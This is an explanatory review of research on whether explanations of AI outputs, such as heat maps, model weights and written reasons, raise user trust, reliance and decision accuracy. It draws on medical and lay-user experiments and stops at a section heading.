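# Does showing users how an AI system reaches its outputs increase their trust in it?

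## What is compared, and how trust is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. Researchers call many of the most accurate systems black boxes because users cannot follow the path from input to output. A neural network, for example, may turn a photograph into a diagnosis through millions of arithmetic steps, none of which means anything to the doctor reading the result. Supporters of XAI often argue that people will trust a system more once they can see how it reached its answer. Experiments have produced conflicting results on this, partly because researchers have used the word "trust" for different things.

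Take a program that checks photographs of skin lesions for cancer. A doctor uploads a picture, and the program can present its result in any of three ways:

- (a) "Malignant, 80%", and nothing more.
- (b) The same verdict with a heat map over the photograph, in which the brightest regions counted most towards the verdict.
- (c) The same verdict with written reasons, such as an irregular border and uneven colour.

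Most of this research defines an explanation broadly, as anything shown to the user as an account of how or why the system reached its output. The typical experiment compares (b) or (c) with (a), the output-only condition, and keeps the photograph and the verdict the same. If the experimenters randomly assign doctors to the versions, any difference in what the doctors feel or do must come from the explanation or from chance.

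### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definition of trust in AI research comes from older work on autopilots and factory controls. In their review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". This definition does not apply to a doctor who already has the biopsy result, because nothing depends on the program's verdict. Jacovi et al. concluded in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

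Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the user's decision follows the system's output. Lee and See placed trust in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. Other factors intervene along the chain, so a doctor may trust a program but skip it because it takes too long to open, or may doubt it but follow it anyway at the end of a long shift.

Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Jacovi and Miller call a system trustworthy if it can keep a particular "contract", meaning whatever the user is counting on it to do. The lesion program might keep a contract to diagnose correctly on average but break one to diagnose equally well on dark and light skin.

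Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Following a system when it is wrong is over-reliance. Lee and See describe a case on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, where the crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Rejecting a system when it is right is under-reliance. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

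An explanation can raise trust and make decisions worse at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program judges 100 lesions and gets 80 right:

| | Verdict only | Verdict with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Right verdicts the doctors follow, out of 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong verdicts the doctors follow, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| All verdicts the doctors follow, out of 100 | 80 | 92 |
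| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 76 |

With the heat map, the doctors accept four right verdicts they would otherwise have rejected, but they also accept eight more wrong ones. A hospital that only surveyed its doctors would call the heat map a success. Jacovi and Miller cite a similar real case, in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

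They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. If doctors' trust ratings barely change after researchers make a classifier much worse, their trust was based on something else, perhaps a polished interface.

An explanation can also improve calibration without changing average trust. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right only half the time but makes most of its errors in certain kinds of cases. If an explanation reveals this pattern, users can follow the model on the cases it handles well and ignore it on the rest. Their trust should then rise on some cases and fall on others, so a single rating at the end of the session might show no change.

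### What users see as the system's logic

Designers present several quite different things as the "internal logic" of a system. Only some of them are the computation that produced the output.

| Explanation | In the lesion example | Relation to the computation |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretable model's own rules or weights | A points score: two for an uneven border, one for large diameter, "malignant" from three upwards | The computation itself |
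| Feature attribution | The heat map | A description, usually from a separate method |
| Similar past cases | Five earlier lesions that resemble this one, four of them malignant | A description, unless the model decides by comparing cases |
| Counterfactual | "The output would have been 'benign' if the border had been even" | A statement about inputs and outputs, silent on the steps between |
| Displayed reasoning | Step-by-step text from a language model before or beside its verdict | Text that can influence the verdict if it comes first, but no record of the network's arithmetic |

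*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) treats heat maps as the prototypical explanation in medical AI. One simple way to make one is to cover a patch of the photograph, run the classifier again and record how far its 80% output falls, then repeat this for every patch. The patches that lower the output most when covered get the brightest colour. This is a post hoc explanation, because a separate method produces it after the output. It shows only where the classifier's evidence lay, so a bright patch on the lesion's edge does not show whether the edge's shape or its colour mattered.

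Another post hoc method fits a second, simpler model to the black box. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call this model induction. Researchers run many inputs through the original system, observe the outputs, and infer an approximate model that people can read. The user then reads the simpler model's rules, but that model may give a different output from the original for the lesion in question.

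One argument against using interpretable models everywhere is that they may be less accurate. Gunning and Aha saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end, though their graph of this was notional. Blackman and Veerapen report, however, that Cynthia Rudin denies that deep learning necessarily predicts better than interpretable models do.

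Displayed reasoning does not fit neatly into either group. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so reasoning can shape the verdict only if the model writes it first. Even then, the reasoning may not match what actually drove the verdict.

### Four ways to fall short of a full explanation

Blackman and Veerapen point out that engineers could, in principle, completely describe the inner workings of even the most complex program, but the description would be too unwieldy for anyone to understand. Any explanation a doctor can use in a clinic therefore leaves something out, and different ways of leaving things out have different consequences.

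Four things might have produced the 80%: an uneven border, mixed colour, a large diameter, and a ruler lying beside the lesion. The ruler would count because, in the training photographs, doctors had tended to measure the lesions that worried them.

- A shorter explanation lists all four factors in a line, without detail.
- A selective explanation names the border and the colour and omits the rest.
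- A simplified explanation replaces a complicated relation with an easy one. It might state that wider lesions are more suspicious, when the network responds to width only where the colour is also mixed.
- An unfaithful explanation cites asymmetry, which played no part.

A full-page explanation can look complete and still be unfaithful. A selective explanation can mislead just as badly, even though every statement in it is true. If it leaves out the ruler, the doctor doesn't learn the one fact that would have made them cautious.

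Faithfulness is also separate from whether the verdict is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, discusses work on imperfect explanations, in which a correct prediction comes with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse. A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict is often the most useful kind, since it gives the user a reason to reject the verdict.

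Researchers sometimes make explanations partial on purpose. Gunning and Aha describe a test condition in which users receive explanations with pieces removed, so that evaluators can find out which pieces matter. Raees and Papangelis instead connect partial explanations to making users stop and reflect on the decision themselves.

### Rating scales

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it by asking users about it. The most common instrument is a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. Seven items express trust, for example that the system is dependable, and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, and many researchers since have reversed the scores on the distrust items and averaged all twelve.

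Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether trust in AI can be measured on a single scale. They had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate what they saw. The ratings fitted two scales rather than one, with trust and distrust able to vary separately. A doctor might score high on both if she is confident in a diagnostic program on ordinary moles but wary of it on rare cancers. A single averaged score would hide that difference, and it would also hide the effect of an explanation that increased both trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues are even more critical of single questions and home-made scales, which are rarely validated and make results hard to compare across studies.

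### Measures of behaviour

To measure reliance, most experimenters have the user decide first, then show the system's output, then let the user revise. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the system's output, and the switching rate is the share of decisions that the user changes after seeing that output. The agreement rate overstates reliance because it includes cases in which the user had already made the same decision. Neither measure accounts for whether the output was correct.

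Newer measures focus on cases where the user's first answer and the advice differ. Relative AI reliance is how often users whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often users whose first answer was right keep it when the advice is wrong. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people accepted correct advice more often with explanations that included examples than with feature-based explanations. But people who saw examples rejected wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The intervals around both differences were wide, from about 1% to 25% for the loss of self-reliance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

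When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a 40% chance that a lesion is cancerous, the program estimates 60%, and the doctor then settles on 55%. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so the doctor moved three-quarters of the way to the program's estimate. A score of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The score is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets, found average shifts of 32%, 37% and 48% towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality.

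Averages of this measure need careful interpretation, because earlier experiments showed that people often choose either their own number or the advisor's instead of blending the two. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that moving part of the way was the most common strategy and that people fairly rarely adopted advice in full. The mix varied widely, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. An average of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone goes halfway or from one in which half the people adopt the advice and half ignore it, so an explanation could shift people from the first pattern to the second without changing the average. The score also doesn't show whether people moved closer to the truth. If the lesion the doctor assessed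 was benign, the move from 40% to 55% was in the wrong direction, but it still scores 0.75.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments to show how much the choice of measure matters. Lai and Tan asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a model, and found that heat maps and examples increased "trust", meaning the percentage of the model's predictions that people followed. Cheng and colleagues showed people the workings of a university admissions algorithm, and found that participants understood it better but that their "trust", measured on a survey scale, did not change. The two results need not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured reliance while Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

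Self-reported trust is only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on the system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so differences in self-report accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) also notes gaps between self-report and behaviour in several of the studies it covers. A higher trust score is therefore weak evidence that people will follow a system more, and by itself is no evidence that they should. Ratings of how useful an explanation seemed need the same caution.

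### Where the assumption came from

Early AI systems worked mostly by explicit logic and could print a trace of their inference steps. Gunning and Aha note that these traces became the basis for explanation. Machine learning systems performed better but produced no readable trace. In August 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, presented a programme to address this problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides for prospective contractors, shows the user of an ordinary system asking "When can I trust you?" and the user of an explainable one saying "I know when to trust you."

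Research ran from May 2017 to 2021, with eleven teams building explainable systems and another working on the psychology of explanation. The stated aim was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. An explanation that taught a user to distrust a bad recommendation would meet this aim. The evaluation plan covered users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance, and "appropriate future use and trust". According to *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020), the announcement brought the phrase "appropriate trust" into common use among researchers.

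Later accounts sometimes omitted the qualifier. The abstract of *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective, gave the goal as helping users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still uses DARPA's definition of the field, with users' trust as the primary objective, and reports that many researchers consider understanding how a system works internally key to building that trust. Jacovi and Miller had already objected to the usual claim that XAI exists to increase users' trust. They argued that an explanation should make the system itself more trustworthy, raise trust in a system that deserves it, or raise distrust in one that does not.

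## Reasons to expect explanations to raise, lower or not change trust

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms through which an explanation might affect trust. Some would raise trust regardless of how good the system is, and others would lower it. Another should raise trust when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong. Several can act on the same user at once, so theory alone does not predict whether trust will rise or fall overall.

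### How an explanation could change trust

Designers usually intend explanations to help users check outputs. A doctor who learns that the lesion program relied on an uneven border can look at the border herself. If it is uneven, she has a reason to accept the verdict, and if the brightest part of the heat map lies on a ruler, she has a reason to reject it. Users who can check outputs this way should trust right ones more and wrong ones less. Jacovi and Miller call this kind of trust intrinsic and set two conditions for it. The user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match the user's existing beliefs about good reasoning. A layperson may follow every branch of a small decision tree and gain no intrinsic trust, because they do not know how an expert would approach the task. Checking should therefore help experts more than novices.

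An explanation can also make users feel they understand more than they do. Rozenblit and Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that their participants first rated, on a 7-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

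Those participants had to produce explanations, whereas the user of an AI system receives one, but the illusion probably carries over. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, because they assume that understanding it at one level means understanding the level beneath. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. A doctor who has learned to read heat maps could easily believe that they also understand how the classifier works. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the illusion could grow when people overestimate a source's knowledge or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

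If this mechanism dominates, trust ratings should rise equally for right and wrong outputs, then drop when users have to explain the system's reasoning in their own words. Such a drop would be ambiguous, however, because *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Users might have lost confidence in general rather than found a particular gap in their knowledge of the system.

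An explanation may reassure even users who barely read it, if they take its presence as a sign that the developers were careful. Trust would then rise regardless of what the explanation says. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which empty explanations produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. It also cites work in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations of untrained models, which had learned nothing and so had no reasoning to explain.

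Other explanations lower trust by exposing a flaw. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. A visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The prediction may well have been accurate, but it would fail in a hospital where religious visits followed different customs. In another case, researchers found that some systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on the letter that marks the right side of the image, or on how the patient was positioned. Doctors who learned this would rightly trust the systems less.

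A model can be right even when its explanation conflicts with what the user expects. One well-known model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, because hospitals gave those patients aggressive intensive care. Supporters of explainability cite this as a dangerous mistake that an explanation can catch. The philosopher Alex London, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, replies that it is a mistake only if the model is supposed to estimate risk before treatment. If the model is supposed to predict who will probably die under current practice, it may be correct, and a doctor who rejected it because of the explanation might be discarding a sound prediction. Users are also likely to accept some wrong predictions, since people more readily believe explanations that confirm what they already thought.

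Finally, an explanation may give the user too much to process. Abgrall and colleagues report that clinicians seem less able to spot and correct major errors when they use models that highlight explainability, and that "information overload" may be part of the reason. Overload could increase over-reliance without changing reported trust, because a tired user stops checking. It could also lead users to ignore the explanation. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) shows that giving up on explanations can be rational. In its mathematical model, a user decides after each failed attempt at explanation whether to try again. If she began very unsure of her chances, each failure lowers the benefit she expects from the next attempt, and she may stop before any explanation succeeds.

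### What an explanation does to a user who updates correctly

These mechanisms describe how users might respond to an explanation. To judge whether a change in trust is justified, it helps to work out how the explanation would affect the trust of someone who weighed the evidence perfectly.

Suppose the lesion program is right in 70% of cases and the doctor knows this, so before seeing any explanation she believes each verdict with probability 0.70. She finds the explanation convincing in 90% of the cases where the verdict is right and in 50% of those where it is wrong. For 100 lesions this gives:

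| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Total | Belief that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation convincing | 63 | 15 | 78 | 63 / 78 = 0.81 |
| Explanation unconvincing | 7 | 15 | 22 | 7 / 22 = 0.32 |

Her belief rises to 0.81 in 78 cases and falls to 0.32 in 22. The average is 0.78 × 0.81 + 0.22 × 0.32, which is 0.70 again. This is no accident of the chosen figures. By the rules of probability,

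P(right) = P(right | convincing) × P(convincing) + P(right | unconvincing) × P(unconvincing)

and so the average belief after the evidence must equal the belief before it. If the doctor could foresee that explanations would raise her trust on average, she should have raised it already.

The explanations still improve the doctor's decisions, even though her average trust stays the same. Assume the only choices are "malignant" and "benign", so that rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right answer. Without explanations, the doctor does best to follow every verdict, and she gets 70 of the 100 right. With them, she follows the 78 verdicts with convincing explanations and reverses the other 22. She is then right in 63 of the cases where she follows the verdict and 15 of those where she reverses it, for a total of 78.

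*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) sets an upper limit on such gains. A perfectly rational observer who could extract everything relevant from the photograph would learn nothing more from the verdict or its explanation, since the program derived both from that photograph. An explanation can improve decisions by at most the difference between the best decisions possible with the photograph and the best possible without it. It helps real doctors only because they miss or misjudge some of what the photograph shows.

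Now suppose the program's explanations become more persuasive without becoming more informative. They are now convincing in 90% of cases whether the program is right or wrong, but the doctor still assumes the rate for wrong cases is 50%. She sees 90 convincing explanations in every 100 and believes each of those verdicts with probability 0.81. She believes the other ten with probability 0.32. Her average belief rises to 0.90 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.32, or about 0.76, although the program is still right only 70% of the time. If she knew the true rates, she would see that a convincing explanation carried no information (63 / 90 = 0.70), and her belief would stay at 0.70. Her decisions also get worse, because she follows 27 of the 30 wrong verdicts and reverses seven right ones. She ends with 66 correct answers, four fewer than she would have without explanations.

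An average rise in trust is therefore warranted only if the user began with too little. If the program had been right in 85% of cases and the doctor had started at 0.70, the original explanations would have raised her average trust to about 0.73, closer to the program's actual accuracy. Experimenters who know only that explanations raised mean trust cannot tell this case from the harmful one. They also need to know how accurate the system was and how accurate users thought it was at the start.

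The calculation covers only one part of trust, the belief that an output is right. An explanation might also help a doctor justify a decision to a patient, and this might make her more willing to use the program even if she thinks it is right just as often as before. Trust can also be at the correct level but have the wrong cause, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense.

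### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, in high-stakes settings, developers should build models that people can read directly instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasons that if a separate explanation matched everything the original model computed, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. Every post hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is correct 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% is wrong, so they cannot trust the explanation or the black box.

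An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may still misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race as a separate factor. Rudin also argues that heat maps reveal little, and compares two made for the same photograph of a dog. One explains why the image might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, yet the maps look almost the same. A demonstration that included only the husky map would give viewers false confidence.

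Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself" and may well lead to distrust. COMPAS, for instance, does not consider how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the formula would notice the omission and know to allow for it. On this view, an interpretable model may be working as it should even when users reject it.

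Rudin denies that readable models must predict less well, most firmly for structured data such as medical records, and draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements. Blackman and Veerapen counter that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall. That is correct, but the two can be equally accurate, and Rudin argues that in many applications they are. The counterargument also compares the best conceivable algorithms, whereas hospitals choose among those that developers have managed to build and debug.

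Rudin's claim that an imperfect explanation cannot support trust is too strong. In the worked example, explanations were convincing for half of all wrong verdicts, yet they still raised the number of correct decisions from 70 to 78. The doctor did need a good idea of how often the explanations misled her. Few users of post hoc explanations know this, which is the better argument for Rudin's position. Hatherley and colleagues also defend approximate explanations, arguing that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that people rely on human experts whose explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements.

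### Whether proven accuracy is enough

People often trust a doctor because of a long record of correct diagnoses, without following the doctor's reasoning. Jacovi and Miller call the equivalent for AI extrinsic trust, and in their account it doesn't require an explanation. It can come from an expert's assessment, the system's performance in actual use, or test sets. Trust based on test sets is warranted if the tests represent the cases the user will meet.

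London makes the strongest case for relying on test results in medicine. As Blackman and Veerapen present it, the argument starts from how little doctors know about causes. Clinicians routinely use treatments without knowing why they work, and other writers who agree with London give lithium as an example. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Rigorous testing is therefore often a better guide than an account of why something should work. If a hospital picks a less accurate diagnostic tool because its staff can understand it, some patients will suffer avoidable illness or die.

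Critics reply that the comparison with drugs is a poor one, because a drug's effects carry over to new settings more reliably than an algorithm's accuracy does. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but it could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this problem calls for openness about how a system was developed rather than explanations of single outputs, because clinicians can then compare their own patients with the people in the training data. That comparison works for age or ethnicity, but it would work less well for lighting if nobody had recorded it.

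Other critics deny that accuracy is the right basis for trust. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, summarise two such views. Christian Herzog holds that trust also needs justification, transparency and accountability, and Florian Boge and Axel Mosig demand that medical explanations be testable and tied to causal hypotheses. Mattioli and Pelillo themselves warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may create misplaced confidence, as happened in the second calculation above.

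Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, support both thorough evaluation by default and explanations. They point out that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients. Explanations could help developers discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. This is a good argument for showing explanations to developers, but it gives less reason to show them to doctors treating patients.

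A track record alone doesn't help the doctor distinguish the program's right answers from its wrong ones, and London's argument does not remove this limit. If she knows only that the program is right 70% of the time, she has to be 70% confident in its answer for every lesion. To judge individual answers better, she needs information that differs between right and wrong cases. An explanation might supply it, but so might a reliable confidence score. Jacovi and Miller mention calibrated probabilities as one way to let users anticipate when a model will be correct.

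### The "false hope" argument

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods of explaining AI decisions about individual patients can provide the transparency and trust among health workers that explanations are expected to bring. As Cinà and colleagues restate it, the paper's core argument is that clinicians often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor assumes that the network recognised the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same region. Explaining an output also does not justify it, since even a perfectly accurate account of the model's steps would not establish that the diagnosis was correct.

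Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing, where specialists look across many cases for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of her talks. Later evidence supports some of the pessimism about heat maps. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which tools that used them consistently did worse than radiologists at spotting lesions on X-rays. But a map that matches the radiologists poorly could still be faithful, because the classifier itself may have been using the wrong region.

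Cinà and colleagues accept the problem for images but not for all medical data, because a blood glucose level in a health record has a clear meaning by itself, unlike a pixel. If an explanation singles out glucose and body mass index, a clinician can judge whether they are sensible reasons for the prediction. She may also see that the model has treated a worrying lab result as harmless, and distrust it for that patient. Cinà and colleagues recommend training for users who misread explanations. They observe that researchers routinely misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that significance testing should end. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because misuse of p-values has persisted among people with plenty of training.

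Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They conclude that it need not be, provided that a clinician makes the decision and treats the output as one piece of evidence among several. They oppose black boxes that make decisions on their own. They argue that medicine already tolerates a lot of opacity, since up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom and about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines lack direct evidence. Some writers who agree with them add that critics hold AI to a stricter standard than doctors. Defenders of explainability argue that a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with an unexplained output has no rational way to settle the disagreement. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can still weigh the output against the rest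 of the clinical picture. She can, but without reasons to examine, she has only the program's general reliability to weigh against her own judgement of the case.

Their conclusion is about whether explanations are necessary. A hospital may be justified in using an unexplained tool even if explanations would improve its doctors' decisions, and an explanation required by law or ethics might not improve those decisions. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) find limits in both camps and propose "institutional explanations", which cover how a company designed the system, tried to avoid bias and worked with clinicians. This information could correct a doctor's starting level of trust, the 0.70 in the example, but she could not use it to decide which of the next hundred verdicts to reject.

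## Experiments with lay users: an explanation against the output alone

In most experiments on this question, researchers recruit members of the public online and pay them a few dollars each. Explanations often raise trust ratings in these experiments. Their effect on reliance is less consistent, and some explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers.

### A visible model of apartment prices

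Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, mostly with help from a statistical model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. Each bathroom, for example, added $350,000, and each square foot added $1,000. Some participants saw these weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so participants received the same advice from either one. The weights shown were the ones the model actually used, so unfaithful explanations could not affect the result.

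In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten New York apartments, learning the real price after each guess, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting what the model would output, so the explanation taught them how it worked. They were also more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box were in that model's, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale (d = 0.23, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation). But they did not follow their model more closely on ordinary apartments, where the two groups' estimates were equally far from the model's. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

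Even the rise in confidence is uncertain. The two groups differed both in whether they saw the weights and in how many features the model used, so some of the effect may have come from the model's simplicity. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and typical US prices, the difference shrank to d = 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

Another experiment, with 999 people, measured weight of advice. Participants estimated all twelve apartment prices before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. Their weight of advice was about the same whether they had the visible two-feature model or the eight-feature black box. In an earlier pilot, people estimated each apartment's price and saw the model's prediction for it before moving to the next. Those with the visible two-feature model made first estimates that were closer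 to the prediction they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the model's weights from earlier apartments. An explanation can therefore influence a decision before the user sees the output, and weight of advice does not measure that influence.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people could catch the model's mistakes. They invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. Participants who saw the weights had the information to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants with the black box, in both the original experiment and the repeat. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who saw the weights also made larger errors than those with the black box, and participants with no model made the smallest errors.

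The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In a final experiment, they gave half of the 800 participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model if they did not get the message, but the difference was not significant among those who did. This fits the idea that overload can increase over-reliance without much change in reported trust, but a direct warning might also have helped people who missed the problem for some other reason. In the weight-of-advice experiment, where people had already studied each apartment on their own, seeing the weights did not make them worse at correcting the model.

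### Accepting right and wrong advice

An explanation can improve people's decisions even if it doesn't help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. In Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87% and people with the model's help 75%. Anything that made people follow such a model more often would have raised their scores. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a smaller gap in a task where people predicted others' income category. The model was right 75% of the time and people alone 65%. People with the model's help reached 73%, which was still below the model alone.

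These figures come from a comparison in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers then designed tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 for each version of each task. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, as in the lesion example ("Malignant, 80%"). Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the answer, and for the law school questions it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

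On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights for the predicted answer were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

This stable average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made the AI's answers more persuasive without making people better at judging them, much as in the second calculation of the previous section.

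The result was the opposite for book reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes and learned from them to rely on the AI less. But the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews, and those eight were the same for every participant. Five percentage points is less than half a review per person, and a different choice of reviews could have changed the result.

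The confidence scores already gave people much of the help that explanations are supposed to give. In both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence, so anyone who followed the AI on the other 25 would have been wrong only once. Explanations could add little more unless they helped people get the uncertain cases right.

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. When its confidence was high, participants saw highlights supporting its answer. When its confidence was low, they also saw highlights supporting the opposite answer. Participants agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. A person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer, and the extra highlights may not have helped with that.

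More people found the AI's help useful when the explanations were better, but people's answers were no more accurate. On the beer task, 70% of participants called the AI's help useful when a researcher rather than a program chose the highlights for these adaptive explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Participants' comments suggest that few used the explanations to check the AI. Of the 138 people who mentioned using the explanations in the sample of responses that the researchers analysed, 29 said they used them to skim the text faster and only 17 to check the AI's reasoning.

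People's confidence in their own decisions may not depend much on explanations either. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants who received AI predictions were slightly more confident than those who worked alone, but adding explanations did not raise confidence further.

### When an explanation makes advice look too simple

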